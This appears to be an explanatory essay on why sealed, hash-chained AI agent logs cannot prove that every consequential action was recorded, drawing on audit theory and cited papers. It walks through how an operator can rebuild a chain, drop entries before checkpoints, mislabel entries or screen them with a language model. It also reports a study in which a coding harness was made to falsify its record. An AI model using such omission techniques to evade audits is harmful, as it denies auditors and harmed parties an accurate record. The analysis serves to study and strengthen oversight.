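# Selective omission by operators: why tamper-evident logs cannot show that every consequential AI agent action was recorded

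## What an agent log is and what makes it tamper-evident

An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a large language model, that uses software tools to take actions such as sending email, making payments, changing files or passing tasks to other agents. The organisation that runs it is the operator. The model only produces text, so a program called the harness connects it to the tools. The harness carries out the tool calls the model outputs, returns the results to the model, and usually records each step in a file called the agent log.

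People mostly read such a log after something has gone wrong. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed things it should not have. An auditor, a regulator, a court or the customer whose data leaked may then need to find out what the agent did. The reader may also be another company. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a dispute in which one firm's agent delegates a task to another firm's agent, harm follows, and the firms disagree about who authorised it. None of these readers was present, so they depend on a log that the operator kept and that may contain evidence against the operator.

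Such a reader needs the log to have both integrity and completeness. Integrity means that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries since the operator fixed them. Completeness means that every action in scope has an entry. Completeness matters most for consequential actions, which have effects outside the agent's own computation that someone may later need to account for. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two properties strictly separate. It borrows from financial auditing, where an auditor tests separately whether the recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded. Selective omission is an attack on completeness in which entries are left out or withheld because of what they would show. Since 1991, cryptographers have built tools for logs that mostly protect integrity. These tools make a log tamper-evident, which means that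 outsiders can detect later changes to its entries.

An agent that falsifies its own traces against its operator's wishes is a different problem, because in that case the operator wants to know what happened and can help find out.

### What an entry holds and who writes it

Agent logs have no settled format, but the draft formats are similar. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a work-in-progress draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), requires each entry to give the time, the agent's identity and version, the session, the outcome, and one of seven types of action, such as a tool call or a delegation to another agent. The entry must also state whether the harness or other recorder wrote it before or after the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues want more: the action the model proposed, the policy checks it went through, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed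 as a result, and the sources, code and delegating party behind the action. They leave out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

Who writes a log entry matters more than what it contains. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness writes log entries. Thirteen keep nothing an outsider could check. The other three keep an append-only log, but the harness writes that log too.

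Sharif's draft recommends that, in deployments with higher trust requirements, a component independent of the agent should write the entries, such as a gateway that carries the agent's traffic, because it has no incentive to leave anything out. That is plausible if the concern is omission by the agent, but if the concern is omission by the operator, and the operator also runs the gateway, the incentive remains. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about append-only logs in general, noting that a log kept within the operator's own domain may give evidence of tampering but still requires its readers to trust the operator.

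### Fingerprints, signatures and time-stamps

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, the function in Sharif's draft, gives 64 characters whether the input is one line or a whole archive. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) mainly require that the function be easy to compute and that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. Someone who kept only the fingerprint can therefore check years later whether a document is the original. The fingerprint depends on the exact bytes of the input, so log formats also have to fix the order of fields and the way numbers are written. Otherwise two honest programs could compute different fingerprints for the same entry.

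A digital signature is a tag that ties a document to a secret key. Only the holder of that key can produce the tag, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The holder can still sign a different version of the document later.

Under the internet standard RFC 3161, an outside authority time-stamps a document by receiving its fingerprint, adding the time, and signing the two together. This proves that the document existed by that time, but not when someone wrote it. Haber and Stornetta caution that a time-stamp is in general only evidence against back-dating.

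### A chain of four entries

In a hash chain, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. The log below follows the linking rule in Sharif's draft but uses invented four-character fingerprints.

| Entry | Recorded action | Fingerprint of the previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session starts | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent emails the customer list to an outside address | 7c1e | b405 |
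| 3 | Agent pays an invoice | b405 | 2fd8 |
| 4 | Agent deletes a folder | 2fd8 | e96a |

Whoever checks the log computes the last column, which is not stored in the file. They compute the fingerprint of entry 1, compare it with the value in entry 2, and continue this way to the end of the log.

Suppose the operator edits entry 2 so that the customer list appears to have gone to the company's own lawyer. The altered entry has a new fingerprint, say 51c7, but entry 3 still contains the old one, b405, so the check fails there. The operator can write 51c7 into entry 3, but that changes entry 3's fingerprint, so entry 4 no longer matches. If the operator repairs entry 4 as well, the chain passes the check, but its final fingerprint is no longer e96a.

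If the operator deletes only entry 2, entry 3 still contains b405, but the entry now before it has the fingerprint 7c1e. The numbering also jumps from 1 to 3. The log checker in *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, reports gaps in the numbering separately from broken links and altered entries, which helps an investigator tell what kind of damage occurred. If the operator deletes only entry 4, the first three entries still form a valid chain, and nothing in them shows that there was a fourth. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, makes the general point that cutting a valid chain short anywhere leaves a valid chain.

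In the third and most serious case, the operator removes the email, renumbers the payment and the folder deletion as entries 2 and 3, and recomputes every fingerprint. The new chain runs 7c1e, 83aa, 0d72. If the log carries signatures, the operator signs the new entries with the same key as before. An auditor who receives this file finds three entries with no gap in the numbers, matching fingerprints and valid signatures. The file is a valid log, but not the one the harness wrote. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which chains the decisions of robots controlled by language models, notes that chaining does not prevent someone from replacing the whole log with a new one. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an account of an open-source logging package for agents, says that someone can remove an embarrassing day and reseal the chain, and the file will still be consistent.

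### Checkpoints and log witnesses

A checkpoint is a short value that commits to the entire log at one moment, and often to the number of entries as well. In this example, it could be "4 entries, e96a". An outside party that stores or co-signs checkpoints is a log witness. If a log witness had held that checkpoint, the operator could not have passed off the rebuilt log as the original, because it is one entry short and ends in a different fingerprint. Adding a harmless dummy entry would correct the count, but with fingerprints of real length, the operator has no feasible way to construct a log that omits the email and still ends in e96a.

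A log witness can co-sign a log's checkpoint without seeing any of the actions. In the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification for such services, the log sends its new checkpoint, its size at the previous checkpoint, and a short proof that the new log extends the old. The witness verifies the checkpoint's signature and the proof, and checks that the stated old size is the size it last co-signed. If all three checks pass, it stores the new checkpoint and returns a co-signature with the time. In the specification's example, the log has grown from 20,852,014 to 20,852,163 entries, and the witness receives a proof of four fingerprints but no information about the 149 new entries beyond their existence.

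*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), another IETF draft in progress, applies the idea to operators who want to keep their entries private, and strictly limits what they may claim. A log witness that the operator runs counts only as a copy. Entries after the last witnessed checkpoint have no more protection than entries in an unwitnessed log. How much recent history the operator can still rewrite therefore depends on how soon checkpoints leave the operator's control and whether they include a count.

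The short proofs in the protocol rest on a Merkle tree, a way of combining fingerprints in pairs. For the four entries above, take the fingerprints of entries 1 and 2 together and hash them, do the same for entries 3 and 4, then hash the two results into a single value, the root. In symbols, where h₁ to h₄ are the fingerprints of the entries and H is the hash function:

root = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )

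An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For the email, the operator gives the auditor the email entry, h₁, and the combined value for entries 3 and 4. The auditor hashes the email entry to get h₂, combines it with the other two values, and checks whether the result matches the known root. A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log begins with all the entries of an earlier version. An auditor who kept the root when the log had two entries holds H(h₁, h₂). The operator supplies H(h₃, h₄), and the auditor hashes the two values together. If the result matches the new root, entries 1 and 2 are unaltered and still in place.

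With four entries this saves little, but the difference is large in a log of 80 million events. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that proving one randomly chosen event was in a log of that size took about 800 megabytes with a plain hash chain and about 3 kilobytes with the paper's tree. Small proofs matter because tamper-evidence depends on somebody checking the log. If the party that keeps the log knows that nobody will ever audit a given checkpoint, it can tamper with the events behind that checkpoint at no risk. Logs that outsiders can check for inclusion and consistency are called transparency logs. The best known, Certificate Transparency, covers the certificates that identify websites.

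### Three adversaries

The tools above come from people who had different opponents in mind, and none of them had quite the operator of an AI agent.

Haber and Stornetta wanted to prevent the back-dating of digital documents. An inventor who wants to claim priority for an idea can keep a laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages, which are hard to tamper with unnoticed. Digital files have no such pages, and a time-stamping company might collude with its customer. Haber and Stornetta therefore put data from each customer's request into the next customer's certificate, so that to insert a false date, the company would have to alter certificates that other customers already held. They could not rule out a fake chain so long that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it. *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) reports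 that a company called Surety has used the scheme since 1995 and published its current fingerprint in the *New York Times*. A great many people therefore hold a copy of that checkpoint. Omission is hardly a threat in this setting, because the inventor wants the document in the chain.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) considers an attacker who takes over a machine that has been logging correctly and wants to erase the signs of the break-in. In the scheme described in the conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, hashes the key to get the next one, and destroys the old key. An attacker who arrives later finds only the current key and cannot reverse the hash to recover the earlier ones, so they cannot convincingly forge earlier entries. They can still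 delete those entries, but a trusted machine elsewhere will detect the deletion at the next contact. After the takeover, the attacker controls what the machine writes to the log, and Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can prevent this.

Crosby and Wallach dropped the assumption that the log-keeper starts out honest. In their model, an untrusted log-keeper both writes and signs the log. It resembles an agent's operator in this respect, but the events it records come from separate parties, the clients. Clients submit events to the log-keeper, receive a signed commitment in return, and must pass that commitment on to auditors at once. Crosby and Wallach trust a client only while it is inserting an event. Even if the client later conspires with the log-keeper, the event cannot disappear unnoticed.

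With an agent log, the same organisation normally runs both the client that generates events and the log that receives them. Crosby and Wallach need an honest party at the moment an event is generated and passed to the log, but here the operator, who is the potential adversary, controls that step. In Schneier and Kelsey's terms, the adversary took over before the first entry, so there are no earlier honest entries to protect. The log still protects old entries, but they include only the events the operator chose to record.

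Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a widely available coding harness, and made aider falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. This is expected from how hash chains work, but vendors do offer them as audit trails. Designers of the better systems acknowledge this limit. Bindschaedler and colleagues report that their recorder caught every edit, deletion, reordering and fork (two divergent versions of one log) in their tests, with no false alarms, and they explicitly list completeness as a non-goal. They do mention operators with an incentive to rewrite history, but their formal threat model is still the one from 1999, in which an intruder arrives at a definite time and the log is honest until then.

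### Five forms of omission

An operator could hide the email in entry 2 in several ways, and tamper-evidence is much better at revealing some of them than others.

| Form of omission | How it would go with the email | Does tamper-evidence detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The entry is never written | The harness sends the email and writes nothing | No |
| The entry is dropped before a checkpoint | The harness writes the entry; the operator removes it and rebuilds the chain before any outsider holds a checkpoint | No |
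| The entry is deleted after a checkpoint | The operator removes it when a log witness already holds "4 entries, e96a" | Yes, once someone compares the log with the checkpoint |
| The entry is written but not returned | An auditor asks for all external emails and the operator hands over the others | Only if the auditor gets the whole log, or the log can prove a search result complete |
| The category is defined as out of scope | The operator's rules require entries for payments and file changes, not for email | No |

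Even when a checkpoint proves that the operator removed or altered an entry, the reader cannot use it to recover what the entry contained.

An operator can record an entry and then withhold it from someone who queries the log. An inclusion proof shows that a returned entry is in the log, but not whether other entries were left out. A reader with the full log can count the entries against the checkpoint, but operators have good reasons, such as privacy, not to hand over full logs. Crosby and Wallach's partial solution is to give each entry a label, such as "important" or an amount of money, and to store in each node of the tree a summary of the labels beneath it. When the operator returns a search result, the auditor can use the summaries to check that none of the omitted branches contained a match. However, the operator has to choose the labels when setting up the log, and Crosby and Wallach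 assume that whoever inserts an event labels it honestly. If an operator labels an important email "internal", a search for "important" entries will miss it and every proof will still verify.

Omission by scope is the hardest form to notice, because a log can follow its own rules exactly and still leave out the thing that matters. A log's scope can exclude individual fields as well as whole categories. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on some piece of information and none of the relevant entries has a field for it, no one can decide from the log whether the agent kept the rule, however many entries there are. Their example is a log of database calls that omits the queries. There are often good reasons to limit scope, as with the reasoning traces that Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude, so an outsider cannot infer bad faith from the exclusion alone.

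An outsider cannot distinguish an entry that the harness never wrote from one that the operator dropped in time to avoid detection. Zhao and colleagues construct a teaching case in which a company's mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's signed, chained log contains three and passes every check. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route the log does not cover, the log may have lost the entry, or an employee may have used the same account. Without the gateway's record, nobody would have known to ask about a fourth email, and Zhao and colleagues prove that no check of the operator's own entries could have replaced that record.

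## Why a log that verifies can still lack entries

The proof that an auditor needs a record like the mail gateway's is short and depends mostly on its definitions. Zhao and colleagues start from the kind of claim operators make in public, such as that a person approves every external email. The claim becomes auditable once someone has specified four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period in question, the records that would settle the matter and who writes each of them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" leaves these unspecified, so it can't be audited whatever the log contains.

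The auditor can then return one of three verdicts. The verdict is "contradicted" if the records show that at least one action in scope broke the policy. It is "supported" if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions complied. In every other case it is "undecidable", and the auditor has to name the missing record.

### Two worlds with the same records

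In the model, records come from two kinds of writer. The audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out actions, but it never records one that did not happen. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot change or forge its records.

Both assumptions make the auditor's job easier than it is in practice. Real harnesses can invent entries, as the falsified aider runs showed, and real gateways can lose lines or mislabel senders. The impossibility result still holds without these assumptions, because allowing more kinds of error only adds to the histories that could have produced a given set of records.

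A world, in this model, is one history of the period that fits these assumptions, including both what the agent did and what everyone wrote down. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it works from the records alone, returns "supported" only when the claim is true, and returns "contradicted" only when it is false. Write R(w) for the records that the auditor reads in world w. The central lemma is then:

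If R(w₁) = R(w₂), and the claim is true in w₁ but false in w₂, a sound rule returns "undecidable" in both.

The rule has the same input in both worlds, so it gives the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁, so the verdict must be "undecidable". In Zhao and colleagues' illustration, an agent sends emails a and b with valid approvals in both worlds. In w₂ it also sends email c without approval, and the audited party does not record it. The agent's log lists only a and b in both worlds.

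The first corollary extends this to every log of the kind. Suppose that, whatever happened, one more violating action could have taken place without changing any independent record the auditor reads, as when the auditor reads only the operator's own log. Then no sound rule ever returns "supported". In any world where the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. In any world where it is true, adding a violating action that the audited party leaves out makes the claim false without changing the records, so the lemma applies.

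The corollary also applies to honest operators. Even if a firm's agent broke no rule and its harness recorded every email, the firm's own log cannot justify a verdict of support, because a dishonest firm could have produced the same file.

Nian and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tried to measure how much of an agent's run a log covers. Their measure cannot distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may help, but leave the problem open. The markers would not help much against a dishonest operator, because the operator's harness would write them too.

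### Why an outside checkpoint does not help

A log witness that held the checkpoint "4 entries, e96a" would catch an operator who later deleted the email's entry from the four-entry log described earlier. But suppose the harness sends the email and never writes an entry for it. The log then has three entries from the start, and the operator sends the witness the checkpoint "3 entries, 0d72". The witness checks and correctly co-signs it, and every later test succeeds, including the entry count.

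The number in a checkpoint counts entries, and nothing ties it to the number of actions, because the witness never sees an action. Zhao and colleagues state as a further corollary that an omitted action changes neither the signed entries nor their checkpoint, so the two worlds remain indistinguishable. More witnesses, more frequent checkpoints or a stronger hash function would not reveal the omission, because they all work on entries that the harness has already written. Frequent checkpoints do force the operator to decide early what to leave out, which constrains an operator who does not yet know which actions will look bad.

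Sequence numbers help reveal omissions if someone other than the operator assigns them. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes an architecture for recording multi-agent systems in which recorders separate from the agents number the events on each channel they watch, so an omission leaves a visible gap. This guarantee covers only the watched channels, and the proposal lists unwatched channels as a remaining assumption.

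Descriptions of sealed logs can easily mislead readers about completeness. One design goal Bindschaedler and colleagues give is that third parties can verify the log without trusting the operator, although their recorder is not designed to guarantee completeness. Verification lets third parties check that the recorded entries were not tampered with, but they must still trust the operator to have sent every event to the recorder.

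### Refuting a claim takes less than supporting it

One email can refute the claim that every external email had an approval. Suppose the records show that the agent sent the email, and an independent log of approvals, complete for the period, contains none that covers it. Zhao and colleagues prove that the claim is then false in every world consistent with those records. The email was sent, because the model assumes that nobody records actions that didn't happen, and any approval would have appeared in the log. But ten thousand approved emails leave the claim unsupported if the agent could have sent another that nobody recorded.

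Refuting a claim of compliance can also require a complete log, though. The violation here is a missing approval, and the lack of a logged approval doesn't prove a violation unless the log of approvals is complete. If the policy instead banned all external email, one authenticated external email would be enough to refute the claim.

The corollaries give only necessary conditions. They show that a claim cannot be supported without independent records that would have revealed any violation, but not whether a particular set of records is enough. For that, the auditor would also need to know that every action in scope had to pass through the independent recorder, that the recorder worked throughout the period, and that it recorded who acted and every detail the policy depends on. Each recorded action would also have to comply with the policy. The first requirement is the hardest to meet without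 something like a gateway that no action can bypass. In their list of common claims, Zhao and colleagues say that even all the minimum evidence for "every external action is logged" cannot show that no action bypassed every recorded path.

### The March emails

The fourth email at the gateway comes from a longer case that Zhao and colleagues constructed for teaching. They ran no agent and say that the case measures nothing. In the case, a firm has an agent that may read one folder, summarise it and email documents. The firm states that a person approves every external email. The auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7.

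P-7 requires a grant, a signed permission from the firm's authorisation server that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email went out. The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch of documents. Three logs are relevant to it: the agent's own signed, hash-chained log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

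An auditor who has only the agent's configuration (State A) can see that the agent is allowed to email any domain and that the firm set up an approval step. The auditor can tell from this what the agent could do, but not whether the March claim is true. The other four states each concern one email.

| State and email | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Verdict on the email |
|---|---|---|---|
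| B, tx-19 | Names a grant | Holds that grant, approved four seconds before delivery | Complied |
| C, tx-23 | Names no grant, only a confirmation in the chat window | Complete, with no matching grant | Violated P-7 |
| D, tx-31 | Names no grant | Missing for that hour | Undecidable |
| E, fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Undecidable |

For tx-19, the gateway's log also matches on the recipient and the attachment. The second email, tx-23, went to a press address and by itself contradicts the whole March claim. The verdict establishes only that no valid grant existed, not that the user never meant to send the email.

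In State D, the agent's entry for tx-31 lacks the reference number that would match it to the other logs, and the server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. No surviving record contains an approval, either because nobody approved the email or because someone did and the migration destroyed the proof. Zhao and colleagues therefore classify the case as "undecidable" rather than as a violation, and they report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. This is logically correct, but an operator who loses a log on purpose gets the same verdict as one who loses it by accident. Who should bear the consequences of that is a legal question.

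State E is the mismatch between the signed log and the gateway's record. No outsider holds a checkpoint, so the operator might have rebuilt the chain, or the fourth entry might never have existed. The gateway's record shows that the email went out, and the server holds no grant for it. The verdict is still "undecidable" because the claim covers only what the agent sent, and people can also use the agent's account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent the message, the auditor could have determined whether the agent sent it.

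For both tx-23 and the fourth email, the two independent logs show a delivery from the shared account and no grant. Only the agent's own entry establishes that the agent sent tx-23. If the operator had left that entry out, it would have been impossible to tell whether the agent sent tx-23, as it is for the fourth email, and nothing else in the case would have contradicted the March claim. Selective omission can therefore succeed even when an independent record works as intended, if that record does not identify the sender.

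The case also treats the gateway and the authorisation server as independent because other teams in the firm run them, and the IT department and the identity team supply their logs. That is reasonable if the concern is an agent team covering up its own mistakes, but when the concern is the firm itself, all three logs belong to the audited party. The first corollary then applies again to an auditor who reads only those logs, and even tx-19 no longer has an independent record of its approval.

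Zhao and colleagues describe how to test the method by planting known violations among complete records, deleting fields or whole logs, re-signing a trimmed log, and counting the correct verdicts and false accusations. They did not run this test. The proofs do not depend on it, but the case does not show how well auditors would apply the verdicts to real logs.

### Computers that hold each other's commitments

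*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) addresses a version of this problem in distributed systems whose machines belong to different organisations. It gives each machine its own hash-chained log and requires machines to exchange signed commitments whenever they exchange messages.

A node logs each message before sending it. It sends the message along with the log entry's number, the previous entry's fingerprint and a signature on the new entry's fingerprint. The recipient recomputes the new entry's fingerprint from what it received and discards the message if the signature is invalid. Otherwise it logs the receipt and returns a signed acknowledgement that commits it to that entry. Each side then holds evidence that the other logged the exchange.

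The nodes forward these commitments to a small group of other nodes assigned to check the signer. Haeberlen and colleagues call these checking nodes witnesses, but unlike the log witnesses discussed earlier, they fetch the full log. They compare it with the commitments and replay it against a reference copy of the software. If the log now lacks a message that a correct node received, the sender's signature proves the tampering.

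This gives completeness for messages between the node and any correct node, but only if recipients refuse messages that arrive without a commitment. Ordinary email has no such rule. The replay step would also be hard to apply to AI agents because it requires software that always gives the same output for the same input, though the exchange of commitments does not require this.

PeerReview detects only faults that affect a correct node, directly or through a chain of messages. Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate this limit with nodes that lend each other storage, where a borrower must return what it has borrowed before asking for more. Node C breaks this rule in a request to node B, which is an accomplice and does not report it. Node A also deals with B but receives only correct messages, so it cannot expose C.

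Haeberlen and colleagues consider this limit tolerable because a fault that no correct node can observe matters little in practice to those nodes. That may be reasonable for shared storage, but it is a poor fit for AI agents. When an agent misuses customer records or deletes a folder, every machine involved may belong to the operator. The people harmed are not nodes in the network and hold no signed messages.

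Two years later, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov (2009), in *The Fault Detection Problem*, worked out which faults any such system could detect. They sorted faults by what the correct nodes could infer if they pooled everything they knew about messages sent and received:

- A commission fault occurs when a node sends messages that no correct node would send. The messages themselves prove it.
- An omission fault occurs when a node fails to send a message that it should have sent.
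- An ambiguous fault leaves the correct nodes sure that somebody is faulty, but unable to place the fault within a given group of suspects.
- A non-observable fault leaves the correct nodes with evidence that fits a history in which every node behaved correctly.

Detection is possible only for the first two. For non-observable faults, the proof constructs a good and a bad execution that look identical to the correct nodes. A detector would have to accuse a node in the bad execution and none in the good one, but it has the same information in both. Zhao and colleagues' lemma uses the same reasoning seventeen years later for a different purpose.

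An omission fault is a failure to send a message, not a failure to write a log entry. An unlogged agent action can fall into several of these classes, depending on who else was involved. An action that touched only the operator's machines is non-observable. If an outside recipient holds a signed commitment to the missing entry, an operator who presents a log without that entry has committed a provable fault. An operator who ignores a request for the log has committed an omission fault.

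### What silence can justify

PeerReview labels a node "exposed" when another node holds proof of its misbehaviour, and "suspected" when it has not acknowledged a message or answered a request for its log. A suspected node can clear itself by responding. Haeberlen and colleagues separate the labels because a node that refuses to answer looks the same from outside as one whose messages the network has delayed or lost.

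Haeberlen and Kuznetsov point out that an omission fault has no self-contained proof. Anyone can check a proof of a commission fault at any time, because it consists of signed messages. The evidence of an omission is that a message has not arrived yet, and the accusation would be refuted if it arrived later. Omissions can therefore take more messages to detect. With at most f faulty nodes, the correct nodes may have to send f + 2 messages for each original message to detect commission faults, and 3f + 4 to detect omission faults. For ten faulty nodes, that is 12 messages for commission faults and 34 for omission faults.

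In PeerReview, correct nodes can put pressure on a suspected node without proving a fault, by refusing to deal with it until it answers. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov note that if communication and processing times have known limits, exceeding a limit permanently establishes the omission. A fixed deadline for handing over agent logs would work similarly, but missing it would establish only that the operator failed to deliver, not what the missing entries contained.

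None of this catches an operator who omits entries selectively and answers requests on time. The auditor receives a well-formed file with valid signatures, and nothing about the response gives reason for suspicion. To notice that an entry is missing, the auditor has to start from a source other than the log.

### Occurrence and completeness in auditing

Financial auditors routinely start somewhere else. The two properties that Zhao and colleagues borrow from them come from the international standard ISA 315, which calls them occurrence and completeness. The Philippine Professional Regulatory Board of Accountancy's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 315 (Revised 2019)* (2020) reproduces that standard.

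Auditors test occurrence and completeness in opposite directions. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, illustrates this for its exam candidates with sales. To test occurrence, the auditor picks entries in the ledger and traces them back to invoices, dispatch notes and customer orders. To test completeness, the auditor picks customer orders and traces them forward into the ledger. An auditor who samples only from the ledger cannot select an omitted sale, however large the sample. Similarly, going from the asset register to the factory floor tests whether the listed machines exist, and going from the floor to the register tests whether the list is complete.

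*AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, says that a test's relevance depends partly on whether it is designed to detect overstatement or understatement. It also says that more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for poor quality. That objection can be raised against using signatures and checkpoints on the operator's own entries to show completeness, because they make those entries harder to alter but add no information about actions missing from the log.

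Reversing the direction is not enough if whoever keeps the books also supplies the starting documents. Customer orders often sit in the seller's files, and a seller who keeps a sale off the books may keep no order either. Documents from outside the company are better. ACCA recommends comparing what a company says it owes with its suppliers' statements, mainly to test completeness. The British standard on evidence, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)* (2020), notes that auditors also write to third parties to check that a contract has no undisclosed side agreement. In the March case, the gateway's log serves the same purpose as a supplier's statement, since it lists four items and the books list only three.

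Auditors also settle for less than Zhao and colleagues' sound rule. They seek reasonable assurance, which means reducing the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level. An operator could fairly object that a clean log should then count for something, even if it proves nothing. How much it should count depends on the operator. Let p be the chance, before anyone looks at the log, that the agent broke the policy during the period, and q the chance that the operator would leave the violation out. If the log contains no violation, and would contain one unless the operator had left it out, the chance that there was one is:

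pq / (pq + 1 − p)

Suppose that, before reading the log, the auditor puts the chance of a violation, p, at 10%. Let q be the chance that the operator would omit a violation from the log. If q is 5%, a log showing no violations lowers the auditor's estimate to about 0.6%. If q is 50%, the estimate falls to about 5%, and if q is 100%, it stays at 10%. The value of a clean log therefore depends on q, which the auditor cannot determine from the log. Some damaging entries would suggest that the operator records honestly, but an operator who knows this can record minor violations and omit only the serious one.

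## The case for logs kept and sealed by the operator

A clean log should reassure an auditor more when the operator was less likely to have left a violation out. Supporters of operator logs can accept Zhao and colleagues' proof that sealing an operator's own entries cannot show that the log is complete, and still argue that good seals make omission harder and rarer. Their best argument is that an operator that has to finalize its entries within seconds must decide what to leave out before it knows which actions anyone will ask about. Operator logs are also cheap to keep, and they hold details that nobody outside the operator sees.

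### Cost and detail

Sealed logs would improve on what most agents keep now, which, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), is a simple text log that a malicious tool can overwrite. Sealing such a log adds very little overhead. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds per event for their full recorder, and 512 bytes of storage per event compared with 272 for a plain log. They also estimated that committing the log to a public blockchain after every 100 events would cost about $6,900 for 100,000 events on the main Ethereum network, but $2.30 on a network built on top of it.

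Operators also have a commercial reason to seal their logs. Brian Kuan, who wrote the free halo-record package, told Help Net Security that vendors adopt it "because it closes deals." A customer's security team gets a file it can test instead of the vendor's description of itself. Wrapping an agent takes one line of Python, but Kuan said that most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out. Nian and colleagues similarly conclude that the engineering is feasible and that adoption is the remaining question.

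A stronger argument is that the operator can record more detail. A mail gateway can record that an email was sent, but only the operator's systems hold what the agent had read beforehand, which version of a policy check it ran and who approved the result. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in synthetic logs and searched for the safety check that had evaluated a destructive command. A query on their structured fields returned only the right event, while a text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, one of them relevant.

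Dai and colleagues gave three AI models the records of coding agents' runs and tested whether they could identify the fault each agent had faced. The models identified it in 91%, 81% and 74% of runs. Given only the final code, they identified it in 17% or less. Human graders were stricter than the automated ones, so the true rates may be somewhat lower, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

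The same models were bad at noticing omissions. Two of them judged 14 records from which aider had left out a reply, along with a set of honest records. One called 7 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. The other called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest ones. Neither could reliably tell the two kinds of record apart. A detailed log greatly helps an investigator who already has reason to trust it, but the detail is not a reason to trust it.

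### Deciding before the consequences are known

Suppose an agent emails a customer list to an outside address at 10:00 a.m., and the recipient complains at 9:00 the next morning. If the operator sends a checkpoint to a log witness every day at midnight, the email's entry is already fixed when the complaint arrives. If it sends the checkpoint at 9:30 a.m. instead, the entry is not yet fixed, and the operator has half an hour to remove it and rebuild the chain.

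Write t for the time of the action, r for the time at which an outsider receives a commitment covering its entry, and k for the time at which the operator learns that the action looks bad. The operator can use that knowledge to drop the entry undetected only if k comes before r, which is the same as:

k − t < r − t

The right-hand side is the delay before registration with an outsider. The operator therefore has exactly that long to omit actions with hindsight, no matter how long it keeps the log afterwards.

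Shortening the delay costs money, but not much. Bindschaedler and colleagues worked out the trade-off for an agent that produces one event per second, with costs for the cheaper network:

| Events per checkpoint | Longest delay | Cost per 100,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 |

Registration could be much slower in practice. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), an IETF draft on recording when AI systems refuse requests, suggests registering daily for voluntary transparency, within minutes for operators with legal record-keeping duties, and within seconds for the highest assurance. Someone also has to watch the schedule because, as Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge, an operator may delay its checkpoints on purpose.

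A clean log is stronger evidence of compliance when the operator commits to its entries early. Suppose again that the auditor puts the chance of a violation at 10%, and that the operator omits every violation it recognises before it registers the entry. Suppose also that it would recognise 20% of violations immediately and 60% within a day. If it registers entries a day after the action, it omits 60% of violations, and a clean log lowers the auditor's estimate only to about 6%. If it registers them within seconds, it omits 20%, and the estimate falls to about 2%. These figures are invented, but in general a shorter delay prevents only the omissions that depend on later information.

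An operator could respond by omitting anything that might conceivably look bad. This is risky, because an entry that looks awkward today may later clear the operator, for instance by showing that another firm's agent had authorised the action. The operator can avoid some of this risk by keeping a full private log and sealing only a trimmed copy. It could also have a language model screen each entry for anything embarrassing before the harness commits it, which would take only seconds. Early commitment therefore works best against an operator that did not foresee the consequences, and worst against one that knowingly set its agent to do something forbidden.

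### Sequence numbers and heartbeats

The simplest way to detect missing entries is to number the log consecutively, although the operator can renumber it until an outsider holds the old numbers. Numbering also cannot reveal an event that the harness drops before numbering it, because the next event takes its number and leaves no gap.

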